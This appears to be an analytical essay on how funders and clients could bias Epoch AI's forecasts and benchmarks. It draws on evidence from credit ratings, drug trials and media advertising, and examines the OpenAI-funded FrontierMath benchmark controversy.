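Later evidence shows that many advertisers together can also put pressure on a publication. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) examined which mutual funds five American publications recommended or featured between 1997 and 2002. Mutual funds provided 15% of advertising revenue at *Money*, 16% at *SmartMoney* and 28% at *Kiplinger's Personal Finance*, but only 3.8% at the *Wall Street Journal* and 1.1% at the *New York Times*. After allowing for each fund's past returns, costs, size and ratings, the study found that all three magazines favoured the funds of companies that had advertised with them, but it found no such link at the two newspapers.

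The study found no bias in the publications that depended least on the mutual fund industry, which fits the dilution argument, although the *Journal* column mostly reported news and so had fewer chances to favour advertisers. The result for *Money* fits the argument less well. *Money* took about $22 million a year from mutual funds, which implies total advertising revenue of roughly $147 million. A fund company that spent $1 million there supplied about 0.7% of that revenue. Yet spending that much raised the chance that *Money* would recommend each of the company's funds by 0.2 percentage points, when the typical chance was only 0.5%.

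The simple model can explain how such a small customer got a favour. If a customer provides 0.7% of revenue and *q* is 0.5, favouring it is profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below about 1.4%. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimate that eight or nine of the hundred funds on *Money*'s annual list would have just missed it if their companies hadn't advertised. No reader could have spotted such a swap, and an editor could have made it without noticing. Editors at all three magazines had publicly denied that advertisers had any influence.

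Readers lost little, because the favoured funds later performed about as well as the ones they displaced. Similar bias in a forecast would matter more, because a ministry would plan differently for 2031 than for 2036, while two funds on either side of a cutoff may be nearly interchangeable.

Advertisers can also benefit when newspapers leave out bad news about them. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie et al., 2021) found that American newspapers gave less coverage to car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014 when the manufacturer had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Readers' interests can't easily explain this, because people want to hear more about dangerous cars. The equivalent for a forecasting group would be not reporting a result that a client would dislike, which is harder to detect than a slanted report.

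### Do varied sources of income keep a group alive?

Having many payers might help a group survive when one of them leaves, even if it doesn't protect the group's conclusions. Hung and Hager's 2019 meta-analysis statistically combined earlier studies, which had mixed results. Some linked varied income to better financial health, some linked it to worse, and others found no effect. The studies also measured different things, from revenue growth to survival.

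Hung and Hager explain that adding income sources can hurt a nonprofit because each source needs its own skills and administration, and may cost more than it brings in at first. They add that one source can crowd out another. For example, a museum visitor who buys a book in the shop may then feel no need to donate. A foundation might likewise give less to a forecasting group that seems able to support itself on fees. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found that, among 11,335 such nonprofits, those with more varied income tended to have worse financial health.

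Bridgespan (2025) found that over 90% of very large American nonprofits raised most of their money from a single category, such as government funding or fees, despite advice to spread their income. But a category can include many payers. For example, a charity funded mainly by government may have contracts with dozens of agencies.

A modest second source of income may be enough to dilute a main funder's influence. Ruvinsky's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket* reports an interpretation of a 2009 study by Carroll and Stater in which the first 5 or 10% of diversification matters most. Epoch AI raised about $1.7 million in 2025 from sources other than Coefficient Giving, going by its listed grants. That was about a third of what it spent, so it could probably have kept a smaller team going without Coefficient Giving's money.

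Varied income helps least when all the payers get into financial trouble at once. In a dissertation covering 2004 to 2012, Choi found that varied income made nonprofits' revenue steadier in normal times, but that the benefit shrank around the 2008 recession. A slump in AI investment could similarly reduce the benefit for a forecasting group whose clients build AI, invest in it or supply its electricity. Those clients might all cut their research budgets at the same time, when the public most needed to know whether progress was slowing.

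### Which assumptions hold for Epoch AI?

Thirteen equal clients with unrelated interests would give Epoch a fair amount of protection. With *q* at 0.5, honesty would be more profitable if the chance of discovery were above 0.17. But five of the thirteen are AI companies, and none of them would welcome a forecast that AI is about to stall. If such a forecast drove away all five, a group living on equal fees from the thirteen would find honesty more profitable only if the chance of discovery were above 1.25, which is impossible.

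Those companies are rivals on other questions. If a benchmark unfairly favored OpenAI, engineers at Google DeepMind and xAI would have the skill and the motive to find the flaw. The dilution argument is therefore much stronger for Epoch's comparisons of models than for its projections of the whole industry's growth.

The clients almost certainly aren't equal either, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for six of Epoch's seventeen listed pieces of work. Nine of the seventeen were benchmarks or evaluations, and AI companies commissioned eight of those. Staff who build benchmarks may therefore depend on AI companies in a way that Epoch as a whole does not, unless grants would pay their salaries if the commissions stopped.

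Outsiders are most likely to detect a funder's influence in Epoch AI's public data, which anyone can compare with other sources. They are much less likely to detect it in private consultations with investors and governments. Epoch looks for "full editorial independence over publishable outputs" when it chooses partners, but this criterion doesn't cover unpublished advice.

At present, Epoch's grants mostly protect it from its clients. If an AI company paid it $500,000 a year, that would be about 5% of the $10.3 million Epoch raised in 2025. Epoch would then be better off financially staying honest if the chance of its dishonesty being discovered were above 0.1, counting the foundation among the payers who might leave after a scandal. If Epoch lived on client fees alone and earned $1.5 million, the top of the likely range for that year, the same company would provide a third of its income.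 Epoch would then have no financial reason to refuse a dishonest request from the company, even if discovery were certain.

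## Do clients buy conclusions?

How much a client wants the truth depends on what it will do with the answer. A flattering error helps the client in subject-paid work and hurts it in user-paid work. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the client would prefer a pleasing false report to an unwelcome true one.

Many of Epoch AI's clients have both motives, so that test doesn't separate them into two clear groups. The motives in this table are inferences from each client's position.

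| Work by Epoch | Why the client might want a favourable answer | Why it might want a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of Grok 4 and Gemini Deep Think, for xAI and Google DeepMind | A good result helps to sell the model | Developers need to know where the model fails |
| *AI in 2030*, for Google DeepMind | A forecast of growth reassures investors and governments | The company has to plan its own spending |
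| A method for combining benchmark scores, for Google DeepMind | It might rank the company's models higher | The company uses it internally |
| A report on electricity for AI training, for EPRI | High demand strengthens the case for new power plants | Power companies that build too much lose money |
| Research on reinforcement learning, for Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Good news raises the price of any AI shares the fund holds | The fund loses money if it invests on a bad forecast |
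| Consultations for the UK government and the EU AI Office | Officials may want support for a policy they have already announced | The policy may fail if the forecast is wrong |

The third row shows that an AI company can be a genuine user. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Epoch AI that DeepMind uses the method to understand its unreleased models. OpenAI's purchase of the FrontierMath benchmark is another mixed case.

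Publication can change what an investor wants from a forecast. Suppose a fund owns shares in chipmakers and commissions a forecast of chip demand. If the forecast is private, the fund wants the truth, because it can sell before anyone else learns of a predicted slump. If the forecast is about to be published, the share price may fall before the fund can sell, so an optimistic forecast suits it better. Publication makes a forecast easier for outsiders to check, but it also gives some clients more reason to want it slanted.

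### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings offer some of the clearest evidence of what happens when the payer changes. A rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Moody's switched four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), so for a while the two agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

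Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

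Higher ratings aren't necessarily biased, though. An issuer that pays an agency may also show it private information, and the agency may raise the rating because it knows more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this explanation. After the switch, the agencies that charged issuers predicted defaults in a more accurate and timely way, relative to agencies that charged investors.

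Default rates in India, however, suggest bias. Since 2010 the Indian regulator has required rating agencies to disclose how much of each issuer's payments is for services other than ratings, such as consulting. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) used these figures to compare ratings of the same company by different agencies. An agency that also sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+. The difference grew with the amount paid. Companies that bought these services also defaulted more often in the following year than others with the same rating. If the higher ratings had reflected better knowledge of these clients, the default rates should have been about equal.

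Both findings could be true, since charging issuers may have made ratings better informed on average while the most valuable clients still got higher ratings than they deserved. AI evaluators face the same trade-off, because an AI company can offer access to unreleased models as well as a fee. Google DeepMind has bought evaluations and broader research from Epoch, much as Indian issuers bought ratings and consulting from the same firm.

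Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, found a much larger effect in a market where ratings were harder to check. They studied securities backed by mortgages and other loans, using 1,404 deal-agency pairs from 1999 to 2011. They measured each deal's rating by the extra interest investors would normally demand at that rating, so a lower figure meant a better rating. They controlled for loan quality and for fixed differences between issuers. When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, the implied extra interest was lower by 41% of the average. The effect was larger for the most complex deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006, when defaults were rare and an agency risked less by rating generously.

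Long-range AI forecasts resemble the complex deals more than ordinary bonds, because few readers can check the reasoning and the outcome is years away. But the payments work differently. Efing and Hau quote the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as saying that a rating agency typically gets paid only if it issues the rating, so an issuer could take its business elsewhere if it disliked the likely grade. A better rating also benefits the issuer directly by lowering its interest payments. An AI company benefits much less directly from an optimistic report about the whole industry, and its rivals share the benefit.

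*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that credit rating agencies were slower to downgrade companies whose borrowing costs would rise as a result, and less likely to do so, especially when rating their most profitable clients. Legal settlements with the US government did not end the practice. The banks that made the loans allowed for the conflict of interest when they set the price, but later buyers did so less fully. Readers of a commissioned forecast may differ in the same way, since an AI researcher may be better able to judge how far to discount it than a minister who sees only the headline.

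### Why drug trials favour their sponsors

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined the evidence from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

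Drug companies might get better results in the trials they fund because they test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by using trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective relative to its competitors when its own manufacturer was involved.

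The bias was larger in comparisons between rival sponsors. Oostrom found an effect of 83% when she used only industry-funded trials, and 39% when she compared industry trials with unsponsored ones, which mostly had government or academic backing. We would expect this if each company's trials lean towards its own drug. Competition between AI companies could likewise produce evaluations that lean in opposite directions, which would help only readers who see both.

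Researchers have identified three main ways in which sponsors get favourable results without falsifying data.

**Choice of comparison.** A drug looks better against a weak competitor or one given at the wrong dose. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* reviewed company-funded comparisons of newer antipsychotics. Two doctors who weren't told who the sponsors were judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of 30 it was the sponsor's. Some trials funded by risperidone's competitors allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although research had found 4 to 8 mg to be best, and higher doses brought more side effects. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose.

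Dosing may matter less than these examples suggest. Oostrom found that sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs used similar doses and patients, and that the design features she could observe explained only about 4% of the effect. But she also found that sponsors tended to pick weaker competitors. An AI company could similarly ask for a comparison with an older rival model, or with a rival given less computing time per question. In a forecast, the equivalent choice is which past trend to treat as normal.

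**Selective publication.** Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and this link was weaker for other trials. Oostrom estimated that the effect of sponsorship would shrink by 20% to 90% if readers could see the unpublished trials, depending on how many she assumed there were. She concluded that selective publication explains most of the effect. The effect was smaller among trials registered in advance, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result.

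A client who commissions several forecasts and publishes only the one they like best could mislead the public even if every analyst is honest. Epoch AI prioritizes projects it can publish, but makes exceptions, such as advice to governments on sensitive subjects.

In the Cochrane review, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results only 83% as often as those of other studies. Forecasters can also choose how to word their results. If an analyst gives AI growth a 60% chance of continuing, a headline could accurately call this "likely to continue" or "far from certain".

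Standard quality checks mostly didn't detect the bias. The Cochrane review found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. So open data and careful methods are useful, but they don't show that a sponsor had no influence on an AI forecast.

Adding a second funder may slightly reduce bias toward the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. But the difference could instead be because the other funders tended to support trials of less promising products.

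### When the user already owns the shares

In credit ratings, user-paid work has a better record than issuer-paid work. Efing and Hau cite a 2013 study which found that ratings from Rapid Ratings, which is paid by its subscribers, were timelier and more accurate than Moody's. But even investors can prefer a wrong rating if they have already taken a position.

Stock analysts show how this happens. A brokerage firm publishes its analysts' recommendations to buy or sell shares and earns commission when mutual funds trade through it. The funds use the research, so they have a reason to want it to be accurate, but a fund that already owns a share also benefits if the analyst encourages others to buy it.

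*The client is king* (Firth, Lin and colleagues, 2013) matched analysts' recommendations with data on each fund's shareholdings and the commission it paid. Analysts rated shares held by their firm's clients more favourably than their peers did. The gap was wider when the client paid more commission and when the share made up more of the client's portfolio. Analysts were also significantly less likely to downgrade these shares after bad news. *The customer is king*, an earlier thesis by Liu, found that Chinese analysts were more likely to cover shares held by their firm's clients.

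Taking the recommendations at face value cost investors money. Shares recommended by analysts with no client to please later did better than shares recommended equally favourably by analysts under pressure. Other funds seem to have understood this, because they bought less on the advice of the conflicted analysts. The bias was also weaker for shares that many other funds were watching.

A client who has bet against a company may want bad news instead. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (Tang, Peytcheva and Li, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which graduate business students rated two companies, knowing whether an important client would profit from a rise or a fall in the companies' value. The students gave higher ratings when the client would profit from a rise and lower ratings when it would profit from a fall. The bias was smaller when they knew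 the company's other investors were sophisticated.

Students have no professional reputation to lose, so the experiment may overstate the problem. But real agencies do learn what their clients own. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, partly for falsely claiming not to know its subscribers' positions. In at least three cases, the founder, who was also the main analyst, had received that information. The SEC's complaint concerned false statements and doesn't establish that knowing the positions changed any rating.

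This suggests that the risk in Epoch's investor work depends on what the client already owns and whether it wants the report published. A private consultation for a fund deciding whether to buy is probably safer than a public report for a fund that has already bought. Much of Epoch's work for investors is private, which gives clients one less reason to want a slant but also prevents outsiders from checking for it.

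### Google DeepMind's report and its predecessor

Epoch AI has studied almost the same question with and without an AI company as the client. Its director Jaime Sevilla and several colleagues published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* in August 2024. Thirteen months later, Epoch released *AI in 2030*, the report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Both reports measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

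| | 2024 study | *AI in 2030* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Client | None on Epoch's list of paid work | Google DeepMind |
| Question | Is it technically possible for training runs to keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030? | What happens if current trends continue until 2030, and will they? |
| Method | Estimate the limits set by electricity, chips, data and delays within the hardware | Extend past trends, then ask whether any obstacle is likely to break them |
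| Largest training run in 2030 | About 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is likely to be possible | About 10²⁹ FLOP on current trends |
| Main obstacle | Electricity, then chips | No single obstacle looks decisive |
| Will companies pay for it? | Outside the study's scope | Probably, if revenue keeps growing |
| What could AI then do? | An advance like that from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Specific forecasts for software, mathematics, biology and weather |

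The commissioned report's number is smaller by a factor of two, and training runs growing fourfold a year double in size in only six months. The estimates are effectively the same, since the 2024 study's range for electricity alone ran from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The larger change is from "possible" to "likely". In 2024, Epoch left open whether companies would be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2025, it argued that they probably would, because AI companies' revenue was tripling each year and would justify the cost if it kept growing at that rate. AI developers have an obvious interest in this part of the argument, since their ability to raise money depends on investors believing it. But another year of rapid revenue growth was a good reason for Epoch to become more confident.

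The method also changed. The 2024 study calculated how large a training run each constraint would allow, while *AI in 2030* assumes that growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. Forecasters often use this approach, and it has worked well in AI, but it puts the burden of proof on sceptics. Google DeepMind would not have had to ask for this approach, because Epoch had used trends in its own work for years and a client could have known roughly what to expect.

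Google DeepMind probably didn't pay Epoch to raise its estimate of how far AI could grow, because Epoch had already published a slightly higher one. But the agreement between the two studies doesn't rule out other kinds of influence.

First, the company may have chosen Epoch because of its earlier findings. Suppose ten equally competent groups study whether AI growth will last until 2030, and five conclude that it will. An AI company can read their past work and commission a new report from one of those five. The report would be honest, but a minister who read only commissioned reports would never hear from the other five groups. This resembles selective publication, except that the selection happens before the research begins.

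Second, the two studies aren't independent. The same organisation produced both, and *AI in 2030* cites the 2024 study, so a mistake in one could easily carry over to the other. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, a summary of the work with EPRI, also refers readers to the 2024 study's analysis of electricity. Three reports with different funding therefore provide much less evidence than reports from three separate groups would.

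Third, AI companies could also have influenced the 2024 study. Epoch lists paid work for OpenAI and Anthropic that year, and a joint report with Google DeepMind produced across 2024 and 2025. The foundation that provided most of Epoch's grants also had its own views on how fast AI would progress. Any agreement between the two studies could therefore reflect a shared bias rather than accuracy.

Some of the content suggests that the report Google DeepMind received was not promotional. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the report, predicts that few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from AI tools, and that AI will make scientists only about 10 to 20% more productive in the tasks where they use it. It also cites a study in which AI slowed programmers down by 20%, and acknowledges that this study may have used the most thorough method of the seven considered.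 The full report warns that AI models are unreliable and that benchmarks may exaggerate their usefulness.

Epoch AI has also published a much less optimistic view, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which argues that larger data centres take longer to build, with the largest taking several years. It appeared in Epoch's newsletter, where individual authors give their own opinions, so it is weaker evidence than a full report would be. Still, the relationship with Google DeepMind evidently didn't prevent staff from contradicting the company's preferred story.

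The early results don't suggest that the report exaggerated. It predicted that the total computing power of leading AI chips in use would grow 2.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales and total stock are different measures, but if sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. In mathematics, the report was too cautious. It cited proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which AI had shown little improvement, but AI has since proved several famous conjectures. A report slanted to please an AI company would be more likely to overstate AI's progress.

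### Has a client ever changed an AI forecast?

There appears to be no documented case of a client getting Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) or a similar group to change an AI forecast. The closest known example is the exercise on the origin of Covid-19, in which superforecasters briefly moved their estimates after the client asked questions.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that clients have no influence, because outsiders can't see some of the work. For example, clients on retainer can ask Epoch for forecasts of the AI market and get answers within 24 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*. If an analyst softened one of those answers, nobody outside the conversation would know.

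There are also far too few commissioned forecasts to reveal a pattern. Suppose half of independent forecasts favour the AI industry and commissioned ones do so 1.27 times as often, the ratio in the Cochrane review. A researcher would need about 200 forecasts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias at the 5% significance level. Epoch lists seventeen pieces of paid work, and most aren't forecasts.

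Researchers could measure the bias in Indian credit ratings because a regulator forced the agencies to disclose what clients paid for. They could estimate how many drug trials went unpublished because registries listed trials before anyone knew the results. AI forecasting has no equivalent disclosure rule or registry. Epoch names its larger clients but not their fees, and there is no public list of forecasts that clients commissioned but kept private.

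## What happened when OpenAI paid Epoch AI for a benchmark?

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, and the public didn't find out about the payment until the day OpenAI announced a record score. Nearly all the problems are unpublished, and a computer can check the answers. They range from hard undergraduate exercises to research questions that could take a professional mathematician weeks.

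### From pilot to apology

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of the benchmark. Epoch approached several potential funders before it reached a deal with OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and supplied technical expertise as well as money. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems.

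Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 with a paper that didn't mention OpenAI. The best models at the time solved no more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2%. Epoch updated the paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). The new sentence left out that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

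In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had worked without knowing about OpenAI's role. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most had expected only Epoch to use them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. On 23 January, Epoch published the main terms of the deal.

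Some critics mainly blamed OpenAI. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of AI companies' claims, accused OpenAI of staging the o3 announcement to seem closer to human-level AI than it was. Marcus wanted the company to explain how much it had used its access to the problems, directly or indirectly.

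### The terms of the deal

| Subject | Terms for the original 300 problems, as of January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owned all the problems |
| Access | OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50 |
| Evaluations | Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results |
| Sharing | Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else |
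| Disclosure | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement publicly |
| Training | OpenAI had promised, verbally, not to train its models on the material |

Epoch had kept the right to publish bad scores for OpenAI's models, but it needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers why they might want to be careful with good ones.

The promise not to train on the problems wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from scoring many experimental versions of a model on them and keeping the changes that helped. An OpenAI researcher denied that this had happened with o3. He wrote that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and had looked at o3's scores only after choosing the final version, according to a timeline by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. If so, the access couldn't have helped o3, but outsiders had no way to check this, and the statement didn't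 cover later models.

The holdout set was supposed to let Epoch check OpenAI's results without having to trust the company. Besiroglu's apology described the set as a safeguard already in place, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing it and couldn't vouch for o3's score before using it.

The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that even a finished holdout set would be a sham, because OpenAI would still get the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. He compared OpenAI to a rich student who sees the exam questions early and hires help. Fifty solutions would indeed have cost OpenAI very little, but getting them would have taken a deliberate fraud involving several people. Solutions can also slip into training data by accident, and the holdout set offered decent protection against that, though not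 much against fraud.

### Could Epoch have told the mathematicians?

Besiroglu first said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding. A few days later, Epoch said that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

Both statements can be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but not from saying that the sponsor was an AI company. Besiroglu had also said that Epoch told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, without naming it. But in the first account OpenAI's contract kept the mathematicians uninformed, whereas in the second Epoch could have warned all of them and didn't. Epoch attributed this to unsystematic communication, which is plausible in a small organisation working to a deadline. Epoch also had a reason not to raise the subject, since some mathematicians might have refused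 to help an AI company.

Accounts of who funded and owned the holdout set were similarly confused. Meeri, a commenter on the funding site Manifund, noted that Besiroglu had called the set independently funded in December, but according to the January statement, OpenAI owned it. Meeri also complained that Epoch's fundraising page on Manifund mentioned "service agreements with collaborators" but not that some of those collaborators were AI companies.

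### Epoch's own test of o3

Epoch tested o3 independently, although Romer had predicted that OpenAI would never allow it. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that on 18 April 2025, within days of the model's public release, Epoch published a score of about 10%, well under half of what OpenAI had announced.

Epoch offered innocent explanations for the gap: OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it had probably tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI's research chief had also said at the launch that the 25% came from "aggressive" computing settings. The version released to the public used less computing power.

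Epoch's publication of o3's 10% score is good evidence that it was free to embarrass a client. OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems, so Epoch had future income to protect. The low score is also evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, since a model that had memorised them should have scored far higher.

However, the correction came four months after the headline. Romer had argued that a false claim in the technology industry only has to mislead people long enough for a company to pull ahead. Even if nobody lied about o3, the larger number had the attention of investors and journalists for those four months. An evaluator with no obligation to OpenAI could have told readers in December that the company owned the test.

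### Has access raised OpenAI's scores?

If OpenAI's models had learned from the solutions, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 model. Tiers 1–3 are the original benchmark, and Tier 4 is a later set of research-level problems.

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds the solutions back |
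|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant. But the holdout sets are too small to rule out a moderate advantage. For Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the ten-point difference is

√(0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53) ≈ 0.075,

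so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points worse to 25 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. It would help to run the same comparison on models from Google or Anthropic, which have seen none of the solutions. A gap that appeared only for OpenAI's models would suggest that access mattered.

Tier 4 has the better safeguard because Epoch withholds both the questions and the solutions in its holdout set from OpenAI. This largely resolves Romer's objection.

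Google has shown that a company can have its model tested without seeing the problems. For the evaluation in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff typed the Tier 4 problems into Google's system and collected the answers themselves, while the developers saw nothing. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time, though Google had put no limit on how much computing it could use. OpenAI therefore never needed access to the problems to have its models measured. Access was an extra benefit that OpenAI got as the client and Epoch's other clients didn't.

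### Later promises and later payments

In June 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath had "diminished confidence" in its models' results on the benchmark. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access to them and name the funders on release. These promises didn't change the terms for Tier 4, which OpenAI had already commissioned and Epoch released that July.

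In 2026 OpenAI paid again, for an audit of FrontierMath's data, after its own testing had turned up more errors than expected, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to look for suspect problems, then asked mathematicians to review them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

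OpenAI had a conflict of interest because it was paying to correct a test of its own models. It was also better placed than its rivals to find mistakes, because it could compare its models' answers with the official solutions. If an Anthropic model gave the right answer to a faulty problem, Anthropic would have seen only a lower score. But the corrections show no sign of favouring OpenAI. On the revised Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%.

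Because the benchmark was private, few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could check the solutions. The errors found in the audit had remained for well over a year while journalists and AI companies quoted the scores.

Epoch has largely kept its promises with FrontierMath: Open Problems, its benchmark of unsolved problems. The announcement of the pilot, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, names Schmidt Sciences as the funder at the top of the page. Epoch owns the benchmark and sells anyone access to the verifiers, the programs that check solutions. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A buyer can check as many attempts as it likes, while others have to email Epoch and wait. This is a much smaller advantage than having the solutions, which nobody has for these problems.

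Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. The best score at the tier's launch had been about 5%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertised a score of 98% on the benchmark it had paid for. The more precise figure of 97.6% fits 40 of the 41 private problems, compared with 37 for Claude Fable 5. Given OpenAI's access, a lead of three problems would prove little by itself. But *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI model had also found the first known example of a non-sofic group that summer. That question in algebra had been open for about 30 years, so the model could not have seen a solution beforehand.

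One of Epoch's newest tests avoids the problem of access altogether. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 unsolved problems from a public website and requires a computer-checked proof for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two.

### Was secrecy part of what OpenAI bought?

Critics can accept all of these scores and still object to the deal. Romer complained that OpenAI paid in secret and got privileged access in return. On this view, OpenAI was buying the appearance of an independent test, so it had no need to change a result. FrontierMath built its reputation in the six weeks when outsiders did not know who had paid for it. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, called some of the problems extremely hard and thought that AI might not solve the most difficult ones for several years. A score of 25% would probably have impressed people less if everyone had known that OpenAI owned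 the test.

The timing counts partly against this view. OpenAI let Epoch reveal its support on the day of the o3 announcement, when silence would have been most valuable. But the disclosure was only a sentence of thanks in a revised paper, and readers didn't learn about OpenAI's ownership and access until the contractor complained a month later. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to the access than to the money, and the access mattered more for interpreting the score.

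Epoch says in its defence that it approached other funders first, but it hasn't named them or explained why they didn't pay. If they all refused, the alternative to OpenAI's money may have been no benchmark, which would have been a loss to the public. Epoch could in principle have spent some of its core funding on the problems, though salaries presumably took up most of it. A shortage of other funders would explain why Epoch accepted OpenAI's money, but not why it accepted the secrecy. Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder.

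Of the four freedoms, the freedom to publish and disclose who paid clearly suffered. OpenAI controlled when Epoch could name it as the funder, and Epoch told contributors less than the contract allowed. The freedom to reach any conclusion seems to have survived. Nobody has shown that Epoch altered a result for OpenAI, and its reports on the company's models aren't all flattering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, for instance, puts Anthropic's model ahead in software engineering. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI influenced the choice of question, because Epoch says it already saw a need for such a benchmark. Epoch never depended on OpenAI's money to survive, since it also had a foundation's support.

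The damage to Epoch's reputation has lasted longer than the secrecy did. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of research on mathematical reasoning in AI, calls the o3 result "somewhat controversial" because of OpenAI's funding and access. More than a year after the apology, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still carried a note about the funding and access. The arrangement also hurt OpenAI, because readers have a reason to doubt its scores that doesn't apply to Google's.

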